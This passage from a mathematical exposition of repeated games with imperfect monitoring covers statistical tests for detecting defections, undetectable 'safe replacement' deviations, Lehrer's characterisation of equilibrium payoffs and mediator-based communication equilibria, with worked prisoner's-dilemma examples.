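Suppose player 1 defects throughout block 10. She earns 4 per stage in the first sub-block and almost certainly fails the test. Player 2 then defects in the other nine sub-blocks, where player 1 earns 1 per stage. Her average is (4 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.3, compared with 3 from cooperating. She does better if she cooperates in the first nine sub-blocks and defects only in the last, because the block ends before player 2 can punish her. Her average is then (9 × 3 + 4)/10 = 3.1. She can raise it to about 3.17 by also defecting 8% of the time in the first nine sub-blocks, which is within the test's tolerance.

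No strategy can do much better. Apply the inequality above with both η and ε equal to 1/k. With probability at least 1 − k·e^(−2k), player 1 defects in at most a share 2.5/k of the stages of any sub-block that she passes. In the first sub-block that she fails, she can gain one unit at every stage, which adds at most 1/k to her average over the block. After that, player 2 defects and she earns at most 1. Her expected average payoff in block k is therefore at most

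$$3+\frac{3.5}{k}+k\,e^{-2k}.$$

This bound is about 3.35 in block 10 and approaches 3 as k grows. It holds for every deviation by player 1, however she uses her information.

| Block | Stages in each sub-block | Tolerance | Probability of a false alarm in the block, at most | Average from always defecting | Average from defecting in the last sub-block only | Block's share of all play so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
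| 5 | 125 | 0.2 | 0.00045 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00000004 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.05 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.15 | 3.05 | 22% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ | 1.03 | 3.01 | 5% |

The remaining case is a game that ends partway through a block. The first k blocks last about k⁵/5 stages, so block k makes up about 5/k of all play up to its end. Even if player 1 gained a full unit at every stage of an unfinished block k, her average over the whole game would rise by at most about 5/k. The blocks grow slowly enough that the players can use each length once, without the repetitions in the general lemma on joining finite equilibria. The strategies therefore form a uniform equilibrium with payoff (3, 3).

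False alarms do become rare under this schedule, but Chebyshev's inequality alone is too weak to show it. It bounds the false alarm probability of one test by 0.09/(k³ × 1/k²) = 0.09/k. Over the 2k tests in a block, these bounds add up to 0.18, however large k is.

With a wider tolerance, Chebyshev's inequality is enough. If the tolerance is k^(−1/4), the inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm in block k by 0.18·k^(−3/2), which goes to zero. The limit payoff is again (3, 3), but the test is much more permissive along the way. In block 10 the tolerance is about 0.56, so player 1 could defect in roughly 70% of the stages and still pass about half the tests. The tolerance only falls to 0.1 in block 10,000. A tolerance of k^(−1/2) would also make the bound go to zero, but the bounds for k^(−1/4) have a finite sum over all blocks, which helps prove that false alarms almost surely stop.

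### Testing mixed actions

Some plans require the players to randomise. In that case they need a test even if they see each other's actions perfectly, because an action does not reveal the lottery behind it. Capitaine and colleagues study this case. At the end of each batch, the players compare how often each action appeared with its agreed probability, and add up the absolute differences. The test reports a deviation if the total reaches δ. With N players, m actions each and L stages in a batch, the probability of a false alarm in one batch is at most

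$$2mN\exp\left(-\frac{2L\delta^2}{m^2}\right).$$

For two players with two actions each, L = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.054. A total difference of 0.1 means that each action's frequency is off by 0.05, which is the tolerance in the running example. The bound is eight times as high as in that example because it covers both players, both actions, and errors in either direction.

A player can pass this test without randomising, by following a fixed sequence that contains each action with the right frequency. This does not matter if her opponent makes an independent draw at every stage, because her average payoff then depends almost entirely on those frequencies. It can matter if the opponent's actions follow a known pattern, because she could swap her actions between positions in the pattern without changing their overall frequency. For plans that cycle through several combinations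 of actions, Deb and colleagues therefore test each position in the cycle separately. She would gain nothing from swapping in the running example, where defecting is worth one unit whatever the other player does, but in other games she might.

Players may also have to test frequencies because they do not know whom they are facing. Deb and colleagues consider two communities of equal size whose members meet at random and anonymously to play a prisoner's dilemma. Their strategies allow up to half the members of one community to defect all the time, while everyone else cooperates. Members of the other community expect to meet defectors at a known rate, and punish only if they meet them noticeably more often.

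For instance, suppose 2 of 10 members are free riders and the payoff blocks last 20⁵ = 3.2 million stages. The tolerance is 1/20, so a player punishes if more than 25% of her partners defect. Each player who runs the test has a probability of at most 1/20³, or 0.000125, of raising a false alarm. If a third member always defects, the expected rate rises to 30%, and the test will almost certainly detect the deviation.

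The quality of a player's signals may also depend on his own action. Suppose player 2's signals about player 1 are as before when he defects, but no better than a coin toss when he cooperates. If he always cooperates, he learns nothing about her actions, so he has to defect now and then to check on her, and he has to evaluate the signals from those stages separately.

Player 2 must also choose at random when to check. If he checked at every hundredth stage, player 1 could cooperate at those stages and defect at all the others. But if he checks with probability 1% at each stage, independently of the past, she can't predict when he will check. By the strategic inequality, the frequency of the event "player 2 checks and gets a bad signal" will then be close to 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.8d).

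Such checks are slow, and they reduce player 1's average payoff by 0.03 if she always cooperates. To detect the same rate of defection as in the original test, player 2 needs a tolerance of 0.0005 for the combined event. With 100,000 stages, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the false alarm probability by about 0.04, so he needs roughly a hundred times as many stages as when every signal is informative.

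Deb and colleagues use the same idea in a general construction for noisy private signals. For a large number K, each player uses the agreed action with probability 1 − 1/K, and otherwise draws one of his actions uniformly at random. At the end of each sub-block, he counts how often he drew each action at random and then saw each signal. If the frequency of any such action-signal pair differs from its expected value by 1/K² or more, he punishes for the rest of the block.

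The tolerance has to be as small as 1/K² because the random draw selects each action with a probability proportional to only 1/K. The ratio of the tolerance to that probability is then proportional to 1/K, so the gain that a deviator can hide goes to zero as K grows. The payoff loss from the random draws is also proportional to 1/K.

Deb and colleagues use K sub-blocks of K⁸ stages each. By Chebyshev's inequality, the false alarm probability for one pair in one test is at most 1/((1/K²)² × K⁸) = 1/K⁴. Over all K tests, the probability of at least one false alarm for a given pair is at most 1/K³. These lengths make the proof simple but the sub-blocks very long, with 100 million stages in each when K = 10.

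## Which deviations can no test detect?

A test can only catch a deviation that changes what somebody sees, however long the sub-block is. In one extreme case, the prisoner's dilemma without signals, neither player can detect a defection, and (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff.

The running example is at the other extreme, since a defection always raises the chance of a bad signal. In games between these extremes, a player may be able to deviate in some ways without affecting the other player's signals. Such a deviation may still be detectable, because she may learn less than she should have and the other player can ask her what she saw. Renault and Tomala credit this point about lost information to Lehrer, who developed it between 1989 and 1992.

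### Actions that the opponent cannot tell apart

Two actions of a player are indistinguishable if they give the opponent the same signal probabilities, whatever the opponent plays. Let P²(w | s, b) be the probability that player 2 receives signal w when player 1 plays s and he plays b. Player 1's actions s and t are indistinguishable if

$$P^2(w\mid s,b)=P^2(w\mid t,b)\quad\text{for every signal } w \text{ and every action } b.$$

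The condition covers every action b because player 2's choice of action affects what he observes. If even one of his actions would give him different signals for s and t, he can play it at random times to check for a deviation.

When signals are random, the definition has to include mixed actions. Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, point out that a mixture of two actions can imitate a third, even if the opponent could detect either of the two on its own. Suppose the players in the noisy prisoner's dilemma have a third action, half-hearted cooperation, which gives the other player a bad signal with probability 0.5. A player who is supposed to choose it can instead toss a coin at each stage to decide whether to cooperate fully or defect. Her chance of causing a bad signal is then (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, the same as for half-hearted cooperation, so counting bad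 signals cannot expose her. This cannot happen with deterministic signals, because a mixed action is then indistinguishable from the agreed action only if every action in the mixture is.

### Asking for a report

Suppose player 1 has two actions that are indistinguishable from player 2's signals. She sees player 2's action perfectly if she uses the first but learns nothing about it if she uses the second. If the plan prescribes the first, player 2 can check whether she followed it by varying his action at random and later asking her what he did, since she has to guess if she used the second.

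Player 1 can answer without talking, through her later actions, as long as these affect player 2's signals. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, she could cooperate for 20 stages to give one answer and defect for 20 stages to give the other. If player 2 follows the majority of his signals, he misreads her answer with probability at most exp(−2 × 20 × 0.4²), or about 0.0017, by Hoeffding's inequality. Hillas and Liu therefore assume that each player can learn something about the other's actions, and Lehrer's proof for two players uses reports of this kind at random times.

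### When is one action more informative than another?

With deterministic signals, each combination of actions leads to a definite signal for each player. Let f¹(s, b) be player 1's signal when she plays s and player 2 plays b. Her action t is more informative than s if, for all actions b and b′ of player 2,

$$f^1(s,b)\ne f^1(s,b')\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f^1(t,b)\ne f^1(t,b').$$

If playing s lets player 1 tell two of player 2's actions apart, so does playing t. Although t is called "more informative" than s, the two may be equally informative.

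For example, suppose player 1 has three indistinguishable actions, and player 2 can play L, M or R. Player 1 receives these signals:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays M | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed action | p | p | q |
| First alternative | u | v | w |
| Second alternative | u | v | v |

The first alternative is more informative than the agreed action. After seeing u or v, player 1 knows that she would have seen p, and after w she knows that she would have seen q. The second alternative also gives her two different signals, but after v she cannot tell whether player 2 played M or R, so she does not know whether to report p or q. Player 2 can exploit this by choosing between M and R with equal probability and then asking for a report. Her answer is then wrong with probability one half.

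Renault and Tomala (2004) note in *Communication equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* that the definition is equivalent to the existence of a rule that turns every signal she can see under t into the signal she would have seen under s.

For random signals, Hillas and Liu use a criterion from David Blackwell's 1951 work on comparing experiments. The deviator now has to produce a substitute signal with the right probabilities, and she may use a lottery to do it. Write P(u | s, b, w) for the probability that she sees u when she plays s, player 2 plays b and he receives signal w. Then t is more informative than s if there are probabilities L(u | u′) such that, for all u, b and w,

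$$P(u\mid s,b,w)=\sum_{u'}L(u\mid u')\,P(u'\mid t,b,w).$$

L(u | u′) is the probability that she reports u when she saw u′. Suppose her signal about player 2 is wrong 20% of the time under the agreed action but only 10% of the time under the alternative, and that errors are independent across players. If she plays the alternative and reverses her signal with probability 1/8 before reporting it, her reports are wrong with probability 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2, the same as under the agreed action. She couldn't hide a deviation from the more accurate action to the less accurate one this way, because no lottery turns a signal that is wrong 20% of the time into one that is wrong 10% of the time.

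The equation has to hold for each signal w of player 2 because he can compare her report with what he saw. Suppose that under the agreed action the two players always make errors at the same stages, while under the alternative their errors are equally frequent but independent. If she played the alternative, her reports would contain the expected number of errors, but player 2 could detect that they no longer always coincide with his.

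### Why a deviation that passes both conditions is safe

Suppose player 1 replaces s with an alternative t that is indistinguishable from s and more informative. Player 2's signal at that stage has the same probabilities as under s. Player 1 then works out, or draws at random, the signal she would have seen under s. From then on she acts as if she had played s and seen that signal. Hillas and Liu show that she can do this after any history without changing the probabilities of anything player 2 observes. Her answers to any question he asks, at any time, will therefore have the same distribution as an honest player's.

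Such a deviation never makes a punishment more likely, so an equilibrium has to make it unprofitable from the start. Let p(s, b) be the long-run frequency with which player 1 is supposed to play s while player 2 plays b. For every s and every safe replacement t,

$$\sum_b p(s,b)\,g^1(s,b)\ \ge\ \sum_b p(s,b)\,g^1(t,b).$$

The same condition applies to player 2. If a player has a safe replacement that is mixed, g¹(t, b) stands for its expected payoff.

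In the prisoner's dilemma without signals, each action is a safe replacement for the other, since neither affects anybody's signals or reveals anything. Defecting earns one unit more whatever the other player does, so the inequality can hold only if the frequency of cooperation is zero. A mediator would not help. Renault and Tomala (2004) show that when nobody observes anything, a mediator can achieve only the correlated equilibrium payoffs of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such payoff is again (1, 1).

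### A player who cooperates in order to see

In their survey, Renault and Tomala give an example in which only one player's defection is invisible to the other, and in which that player pays for it with lost information. The payoffs are those of the running example. Player 1 sees nothing at all, and player 2 receives signal a, b or c without any noise:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
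|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3; signal a | 0, 4; signal c |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0; signal b | 1, 1; signal c |

Cooperating and defecting by player 2 are indistinguishable to player 1, who receives no signal that depends on player 2's action. But defecting is less informative, because player 2 then sees c whatever player 1 did, whereas if he cooperates he learns player 1's action.

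The two players can't use this difference on their own, because player 2 can't report to player 1. Renault and Tomala state that (1, 1) is the only uniform equilibrium payoff, which can be shown as follows. Player 1's behaviour can't depend on anything player 2 does. If player 2 is supposed to cooperate in a share c of the stages, he can therefore gain c by defecting throughout, so c ≤ ε in any ε-Nash equilibrium. Player 1 can secure 1 by always defecting, so she must get at least 1 − ε. She earns at most 4 at the rare stages where player 2 cooperates, and at the others she earns 1 if she defects and 0 if she cooperates. Both players must therefore defect in at least a share 1 − 5ε of the stages. As ε goes to zero, the payoffs converge to (1, 1).

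Now suppose a neutral mediator exchanges private messages with the players between stages. An equilibrium of this extended game is called a communication equilibrium. At stage t, the mediator recommends that player 2 cooperate. With probability 1/√t, independently of the past, it recommends that player 1 defect, and otherwise that she cooperate. Player 2 doesn't hear player 1's recommendation. After the stage he reports his signal, which should be a if she was told to cooperate and b if she was told to defect. If the report does not match her recommendation, the mediator recommends defection to both players forever.

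If both players follow the recommendations, the expected number of recommended defections in T stages is at most 2√T, so their expected share of the stages tends to 0. Over 10,000 stages, the expected number is about 199, or 2% of the stages. Player 1's average payoff is then about 3.02 and player 2's about 2.94, and both converge to 3 as T grows. Permanent punishment doesn't lower these payoffs because the signals contain no noise, so players who follow the recommendations never trigger it.

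Player 1 can't gain much by deviating. If she defects when she should cooperate, player 2 sees b and reports it, and she gets at most 1 from the next stage on. Player 2's own defections are harder to control because nobody sees them. He cooperates only because he needs to know what player 1 did. In effect, he is a monitor who gives up one unit of payoff per stage to observe. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) studies the same problem in contracts and characterises exactly when a contract can give a monitor the right incentives even though his observations are private and costly.

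### How much can player 2 gain by guessing?

If player 2 defects at stage t, he sees c and has to guess what player 1 was told. At all but the first few stages his best guess is that she was told to cooperate, so he reports a. This is right with probability 1 − 1/√t, which is at most 1 − 1/√T in a game of T stages. (At the earliest stages he should report b instead, but after stage 1 the same bound holds for T ≥ 12.)

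Let Z be the number of stages after the first at which he defects and still reports correctly. The mediator makes a new draw at every stage, so nothing player 2 has learned improves his next guess. To get past z defections, he has to guess correctly each time. Hence

$$P(Z>z)\ \le\ \left(1-\frac1{\sqrt T}\right)^{z}\ \le\ e^{-z/\sqrt T}.$$

If Z ≤ z, his total payoff is at most 3T + z. Each successful defection can bring him 4 instead of 3, while cooperation brings at most 3 and punishment at most 1. He may also earn 4 at the stage where he guesses wrongly, but stage 1 more than offsets this, because player 1 defects there for certain and he gets at most 1. If Z > z, his average is still at most 4. His expected average is therefore at most

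$$3+\frac zT+4e^{-z/\sqrt T}.$$

For both error terms to vanish, z has to grow more slowly than T but faster than √T. Renault and Tomala choose z = T^(3/4), which gives

$$3+T^{-1/4}+4\exp\left(-T^{1/4}\right).$$

For T = 10,000, the fourth root of T is 10, so the bound is 3 + 0.1 + 4e⁻¹⁰, or about 3.10. For T = 100 million, it is about 3.01. The bound holds for every strategy of player 2, so following the recommendations is a uniform equilibrium of the game with the mediator, with payoff (3, 3).

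The bound is far from tight. If player 2 knew that the game would end after 10,000 stages, he would do best to cooperate until about 40 stages before the end and then defect, reporting *a* each time. This and an unpunished defection at stage 1 would gain him only about 20 units in total, or 0.002 per stage.

The mediator has to make the surprise recommendations rarer over time, but not too quickly. If their probability stayed at 1%, player 2's average payoff would stay at 2.97. If it were 1/t at stage t, the payoffs would still converge to (3, 3), but the checks would become too rare to deter him. In a long game of known length, player 2 could start defecting after about 72% of the stages. He would go uncaught until the end with probability 0.72 and would gain about 0.15 per stage on average, however long the game was.

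## Which payoffs can two players sustain?

In a two-player game, undetectable deviations are the main obstacle to cooperation. Lehrer (1992), in *On the Equilibrium Payoffs Set of Two-Player Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that two players can sustain an individually rational payoff if some finite repetition of the stage game has strategies that give this payoff and leave neither player a profitable undetectable deviation. These strategies need not deter detectable deviations, because the players can test for such deviations and punish them in the longer game.

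### Lehrer's theorem

Let Gₙ be the stage game repeated n times. A player's record in Gₙ is the list of actions she took and signals she saw. As before, a safe replacement is a deviation that nobody can detect, even by asking questions. In Gₙ, it consists of a different strategy for player 1 and a rule for rewriting her record afterwards. Whatever strategy player 2 uses, his record and her rewritten record must have the same joint distribution as the two players' records would have had if she had followed the plan.

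Two families of sets describe the strategy pairs that the players can use. It is convenient to allow a small tolerance ε:

- $D_n^i(\varepsilon)$ contains the strategy pairs in Gₙ from which player i cannot raise her average payoff by more than ε with a safe replacement.
- $C_n(\varepsilon)$ contains the pairs that satisfy this condition for both players, so $C_n(\varepsilon)=D_n^1(\varepsilon)\cap D_n^2(\varepsilon)$.

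Let $E_\infty$ be the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs and IR the set of individually rational payoffs. If each player has two actions that the other can tell apart, then

$$E_\infty=IR\ \cap\ \bigcap_{\varepsilon>0}\ \overline{\bigcup_{n\ge 1}\gamma_n\big(C_n(\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

The bar means that limits of payoffs in the union also count. In words, x is a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if it is individually rational and, for every ε > 0, some pair in some $C_n(\varepsilon)$ has an average payoff within ε of x.

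The lemma on joining finite equilibria also describes uniform equilibrium payoffs through finite games, but it requires strategies from which no deviation gains much. Lehrer's condition is much easier to check. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, checking a single stage is enough. Any defection raises the probability of a bad signal, so cooperation has no safe replacement, and mutual cooperation belongs to $C_1(0)$. Yet mutual cooperation is not close to an equilibrium of the one-stage game, where each player would gain a full unit by defecting.

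The proof below follows Lehrer's approach, including his assumption of deterministic signals, so players can send each other messages without errors. With noisy signals, the sender can repeat each part of a message and the receiver can go by the majority of the repetitions.

### Each player needs two distinguishable actions

Hillas and Liu call a signalling structure nontrivial if each player has two actions that the other can distinguish. Player 2 can distinguish two of player 1's actions if at least one of player 2's own actions gives him different signals for them, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The players need such a structure to ask and answer questions through their actions.

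The earlier example with one-sided signals does not satisfy the condition, because player 1 sees nothing. Mutual cooperation still belongs to $C_1(0)$, since player 1's defection would change player 2's signal, and player 2 would lose information by defecting. The formula would therefore include (3, 3), although the only uniform equilibrium payoff is (1, 1). Unlike the mediator, player 1 cannot receive player 2's reports.

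Opinions differ on how hard games without the condition are. Hillas and Liu call them "quite easy to deal with", and Sorin also considers them much simpler. But in 2011 Renault and Tomala listed the two-player case in which one player observes nothing as unsolved. The earlier argument settles the prisoner's dilemma but does not give a general formula.

### Why every equilibrium payoff satisfies the formula

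One half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Suppose σ is a uniform equilibrium with payoff x. For any ε > 0 and every large enough T, no deviation from σ gains more than ε in the T-stage game. In particular, no safe replacement does, so the restriction of σ to the first T stages belongs to $C_T(\varepsilon)$. The average payoffs of σ over these stages converge to x as T grows.

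The payoff x must also be individually rational, for much the same reason as under perfect monitoring. Even if a player cannot see the other's actions, she can use his equilibrium strategy and her own record to calculate the probability of each of his next actions and choose a best reply.

Only the other half of the proof needs distinguishable actions, because there the players have to enforce a plan that may depend on what each of them learns.

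### Reporting on a randomly chosen repetition

To expose a deviation to a less informative action, the players have to ask each other what they saw, but constant questions would take up too much of the game. Instead, the players follow the plan for many repetitions of Gₙ and then report on one of them, chosen at random:

1. They play Gₙ t times. Each player makes new random draws in each repetition and remembers the record.
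2. Player 2 picks one of the t repetitions at random, with equal probabilities. He communicates its number in binary code, using one of his distinguishable actions for 0 and the other for 1. Player 1 meanwhile plays an action that lets her tell them apart.
3. Player 1 uses her own two distinguishable actions to report her record of that repetition, while player 2 plays an action that lets him read her answer.
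4. The players exchange roles. Player 1 picks a repetition, and player 2 reports his record of it.

Sorin's sketch of a related proof by Lehrer describes a similar code, in which players report the signals they received at random earlier dates. As with the random checks above, the players must not know which dates were chosen until those dates have passed.

Player 2 is equally likely to ask about any repetition, so player 1's reports are a fair sample of her behaviour. In the earlier table of signals, player 1 cannot tell player 2's actions M and R apart when she uses her second alternative. Suppose player 1 uses this alternative in 10% of the repetitions, and player 2 chooses between M and R with equal probability. Player 1 has to guess when asked about one of these repetitions, so each report has a 5% chance of being wrong. The probability that 100 reports contain no error is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or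 about 0.6%.

The reports have very little effect on the average payoff. Suppose n = 1, each player has two pure strategies, and t is one million. Player 2 needs 20 stages to name a repetition, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Player 1 needs one stage to report her action and another to report her signal, because after a given action she can have seen at most two signals. That makes 22 stages, or 44 once the players have exchanged roles, which is about 0.0044% of the total. If a player's payoffs differ by at most 4 units, as in the prisoner's dilemma, these stages change the average payoff by less than 0.0002.

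In general, if a player can have at most q different records in Gₙ, the reports take at most

$$2\big(\lceil\log_2 t\rceil+\lceil\log_2 q\rceil\big)$$

stages, where the brackets mean rounding up. The t repetitions take tn stages. As t grows, the reports therefore become a negligible part of the game, however complicated the records of Gₙ are.

### Building a block

Let x be an individually rational payoff that satisfies the formula, and fix ε > 0. Choose n and a strategy pair σ in $C_n(\varepsilon)$ whose payoff is within ε of x. The players repeat a master plan based on σ throughout a block. Let R be a bound on the absolute value of all stage payoffs.

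**The perturbed master plan.** In each repetition of Gₙ, each player follows σ with probability 1 − η and otherwise chooses every action in that repetition uniformly at random. Every sequence of actions then has positive probability, so the players occasionally use every action that could reveal a deviation. If η is at most ε/(8R), these random choices change the average payoff by at most ε/2.

A replacement that is detectable under σ could be undetectable under the perturbed plan, since it might imitate the experiments. But for small enough η, no undetectable deviation from the perturbed plan gains more than 1.5ε. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of undetectable replacements, each gaining more than 1.5ε, as η goes to zero. Because Gₙ is a finite game, a subsequence would converge to a replacement that is undetectable under σ and gains more than ε, which the choice of σ rules out.

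The same argument covers deviations that are barely detectable. There is some ρ > 0 such that any replacement gains at most 2ε if it changes the joint probabilities of player 2's record and player 1's report by less than ρ in total. The tests therefore only have to detect changes of ρ or more.

**A test after each sub-block.** A round consists of t repetitions followed by the two reports, and a sub-block consists of m rounds, so by its end each player has asked about m repetitions. He compares his own record of these repetitions with the other player's reports and counts how often each combination of record and report occurred. He does this because reports that look plausible by themselves may not match what he did. The test indicates a deviation if the frequencies differ from their expected values by more than ρ/2 in total. With a large enough m, false alarms and misleading samples are as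 rare as the players want.

If player 1 fails the test, player 2 spends the rest of the block playing the mixed action that holds player 1 to her minmax level, with a new draw at each stage. Player 1 does the same if player 2 fails. The punishing player does not have to announce the punishment or convince the other player that it is justified.

A player can deviate throughout a sub-block before the test reveals it, so each sub-block must be a small part of the block. K sub-blocks of equal length are enough if K is at least 2R/ε. If R = 4 and ε = 0.1, 80 sub-blocks are enough, and each takes up 1.25% of the block. Lengths that grow by a fixed factor of 1/ε would not work. With ε = 0.1, each sub-block would be ten times as long as the one before, so the last would take up about 90% of the block, and a player could deviate there without any punishment.

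**Restart with a better approximation.** At the end of the block, the players discard their records and return to the master plan. After enough such blocks, they move to a smaller ε, which may require a larger n, a different pair σ, smaller perturbations and longer tests. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so ε comes first, then n and σ, then η and ρ, and finally t, K and m.

### Why no deviation gains much

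If player 1 deviates, she may behave differently in every repetition and use everything she has learned. But player 2 makes new draws each time, so player 1's behaviour in any one repetition, together with the report she would give about it, amounts to some replacement for her strategy in Gₙ. Averaged over a sub-block, her behaviour is equivalent to choosing one of these replacements at random. This mixture determines her expected average payoff and the expected frequencies in player 2's test.

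The probability inequalities for adaptive players show the actual payoffs and frequencies are very likely close to these expectations. Except with a small probability, if player 1 passes the test, her average replacement changed the expected frequencies by less than ρ and therefore gained her at most 2ε.

The players can choose t and m so that the errors over a block of K sub-blocks stay within these limits:

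| Source of error | Both players follow the plan | Player i deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the payoff of σ and x | ε | ε |
| Experiments in the master plan | ε/2 | ε/2 |
| Stages used for reports | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| False alarms or misleading samples | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| Gains small enough to pass the tests | none | 2ε |
| First failed sub-block | none | ε |
| **Total** | **2ε** | **5ε** |

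After the first failed sub-block, player i's expected payoff is at most her minmax level, which is no more than xⁱ. Her expected average payoff over the block is therefore at most xⁱ + 5ε if she deviates, and at least xⁱ − 2ε if she follows the plan. The strategies form a 7ε-Nash equilibrium of a finite game, with a payoff within 2ε of x.

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the joining lemma completes the proof, provided the players repeat each kind of block as often as the lemma requires before moving to a longer one. The average payoffs then converge to x, and the possible gain from deviating goes to zero uniformly over all deviations.

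### Why one stage may not be enough

The formula refers to all finite repetitions because signals can help players coordinate their later actions. The following example adapts a game that Renault and Tomala use to show how signals make this possible. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 3 and decides whether to "call" it or "play" it. If at least one player calls, each gets 1. If both play, they get the following payoffs, which they do not observe:

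| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 | Player 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays 2** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays 3** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both call the same number, they see each other's actions. Otherwise both see a blank signal. A player can secure 1 by calling, and the other can hold her to 1 by calling too, so both minmax levels are 1.

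In a single stage, a player can switch from one number to another without being detected, because the signal is blank either way. The numbers the players choose must therefore be best replies to each other. Since the players randomise independently, both must play all three numbers with equal probability, so single-stage strategies lead only to the expected payoff (1, 1).

With two stages, they can do better. In the first stage, each player calls a random number. With probability 2/3 the numbers differ and both players see a blank signal, in which case each repeats their number in the second stage. Otherwise, each calls a random number again. Suppose player 1 called 1 and saw a blank signal. She then knows that player 2 called 2 or 3, with equal probability. Playing 1 again gives her 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from playing 2 and 0.5 from playing 3, so she has no reason to change her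 number, even though nobody would notice. The average payoff over the two stages is 7/6.

In a longer game, the players call until they see a blank signal and then play the same numbers until the end. The later signals are all blank, so neither player learns anything that would give them a reason to switch numbers. They need at most 1.5 calls on average, and each call yields half a unit less than 1.5. Their average payoff over n stages is therefore at least 1.5 − 0.75/n, which is 1.4925 for n = 100. By Lehrer's theorem, (1.5, 1.5) is a uniform equilibrium payoff, although this was not apparent from the single-stage strategies.

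This makes the general formula hard to use. We can show that the players can sustain a payoff by finding suitable strategies for each tolerance, but to rule a payoff out, we have to consider every n. The number of strategies also grows extremely fast with n. If a player has two actions and sees one of two possible signals after each stage, she has 2 pure strategies in the one-stage game, 8 in the two-stage game, 128 in the three-stage game and about 2.1 billion in the five-stage game. A formula in terms of the stage game alone would require only one finite calculation.

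### Formulas in terms of the stage game

Lehrer found such formulas for a weaker notion of equilibrium and for some kinds of signals. For the weaker notion, let Bⁱ be the set of pairs of independent mixed actions in the stage game for which player i has no profitable safe replacement for any action she uses.

The weaker notion is lower equilibrium, which Lehrer studied in *Lower equilibrium payoffs in two-player repeated games with non-observable actions* (1989). The average payoffs still have to converge if nobody deviates. If a player does deviate, her average payoff may rise above the equilibrium level again and again, as long as it also keeps returning to that level or below. Formally, the lower limit of her average payoffs must not exceed her equilibrium payoff. When both players have distinguishable actions, the set of lower equilibrium payoffs is

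$$\operatorname{conv} g(B^1)\ \cap\ \operatorname{conv} g(B^2)\ \cap\ IR,$$

where conv g(Bⁱ) contains all weighted averages of payoffs from pairs in Bⁱ. A payoff qualifies even if the players need one set of action pairs to keep player 1 from deviating and a completely different set to keep player 2 from deviating.

In Sorin's sketch of the proof, the players alternate between blocks that use pairs from B¹ and blocks that use pairs from B². Both kinds of block give the desired average payoff, and each block is much longer than the one before. In a B¹ block, player 2 may have a profitable deviation that nobody can detect, but his average gain falls during the next block, where he has no such deviation. Suppose each block is ten times as long as all earlier play together, and player 2 gains one unit per stage in every B¹ block. His average gain is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, at the end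 of a B¹ block and at most 1/11, or about 0.09, at the end of the following B² block. If the ratio of each block's length to all earlier play grows without bound, his average gain at the end of the B² blocks goes to zero, so the strategies form a lower equilibrium. They are not a uniform equilibrium because player 2 gains almost a full unit per stage on average if the game ends at the end of a late B¹ block.

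One solved case for uniform equilibrium is what Lehrer calls standard-trivial information. After each stage, both players either see the full pair of actions (the standard signal) or learn nothing (the trivial signal), depending on what they played. In *Internal Correlation in Repeated Games* (1991), Lehrer showed that unless the signal is always trivial, the players can use it to coordinate their actions as well as an outside device could. They can sustain the individually rational payoffs of all joint frequencies p that satisfy the inequalities for safe replacements given earlier, even if p does not come from independent lotteries. The game of calling and playing numbers has this kind of information. Its six pairs of different numbers, each played with frequency 1/6, satisfy the inequalities and give (1.5, 1.5).

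The other solved case is the one in which each player can infer her own payoff from her signal, which Lehrer studied in *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* (1992). The set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is then

$$\operatorname{conv} g(B^1\cap B^2)\ \cap\ IR.$$

Observable payoffs help because if player 1 changes her action without affecting player 2's signal, his payoff must also stay the same. When she has a profitable safe replacement, the players can therefore include it in the plan, which raises her payoff without lowering his. According to Sorin, Lehrer first proves that with such signals the formula for lower equilibria gives the same set as the one above. He then constructs equilibria for the extreme points of this set. One player follows a fixed sequence of actions, which the other monitors through random reports, and the player who randomises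 is checked with a statistical test.

In this case, uniform, upper, Banach and lower equilibrium all give the same payoffs. Upper equilibrium requires that the upper limit of a deviator's average payoffs does not exceed the equilibrium payoff. Banach equilibrium uses a Banach limit, a rule that assigns every bounded sequence a number between its lower and upper limits and respects sums and multiples. Renault and Tomala point out that the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is contained in the upper set, which is contained in the Banach set, which is contained in the lower set. When the uniform and lower sets are equal, all four sets must therefore be equal.

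Upper equilibrium is close to uniform equilibrium, but in an upper equilibrium the time after which a deviation stops being profitable may depend on the deviation. Under perfect monitoring, the earlier strategies that delay punishment from stage t to stage 2t form an upper equilibrium but not a uniform one. Their payoff (3, 3) is still a uniform equilibrium payoff, because other strategies can sustain it. Lehrer conjectured that every upper equilibrium payoff in a two-player game is also a uniform equilibrium payoff. A proof that uniform and Banach equilibrium payoffs always coincide would settle the conjecture, but Renault and Tomala still listed that question as open in 2011. They suggest that, without a usable formula for the uniform equilibrium payoffs, a proof would have to use the fact that the players repeat the same known stage game.

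## What did Fudenberg and Levine prove for many players with private signals?

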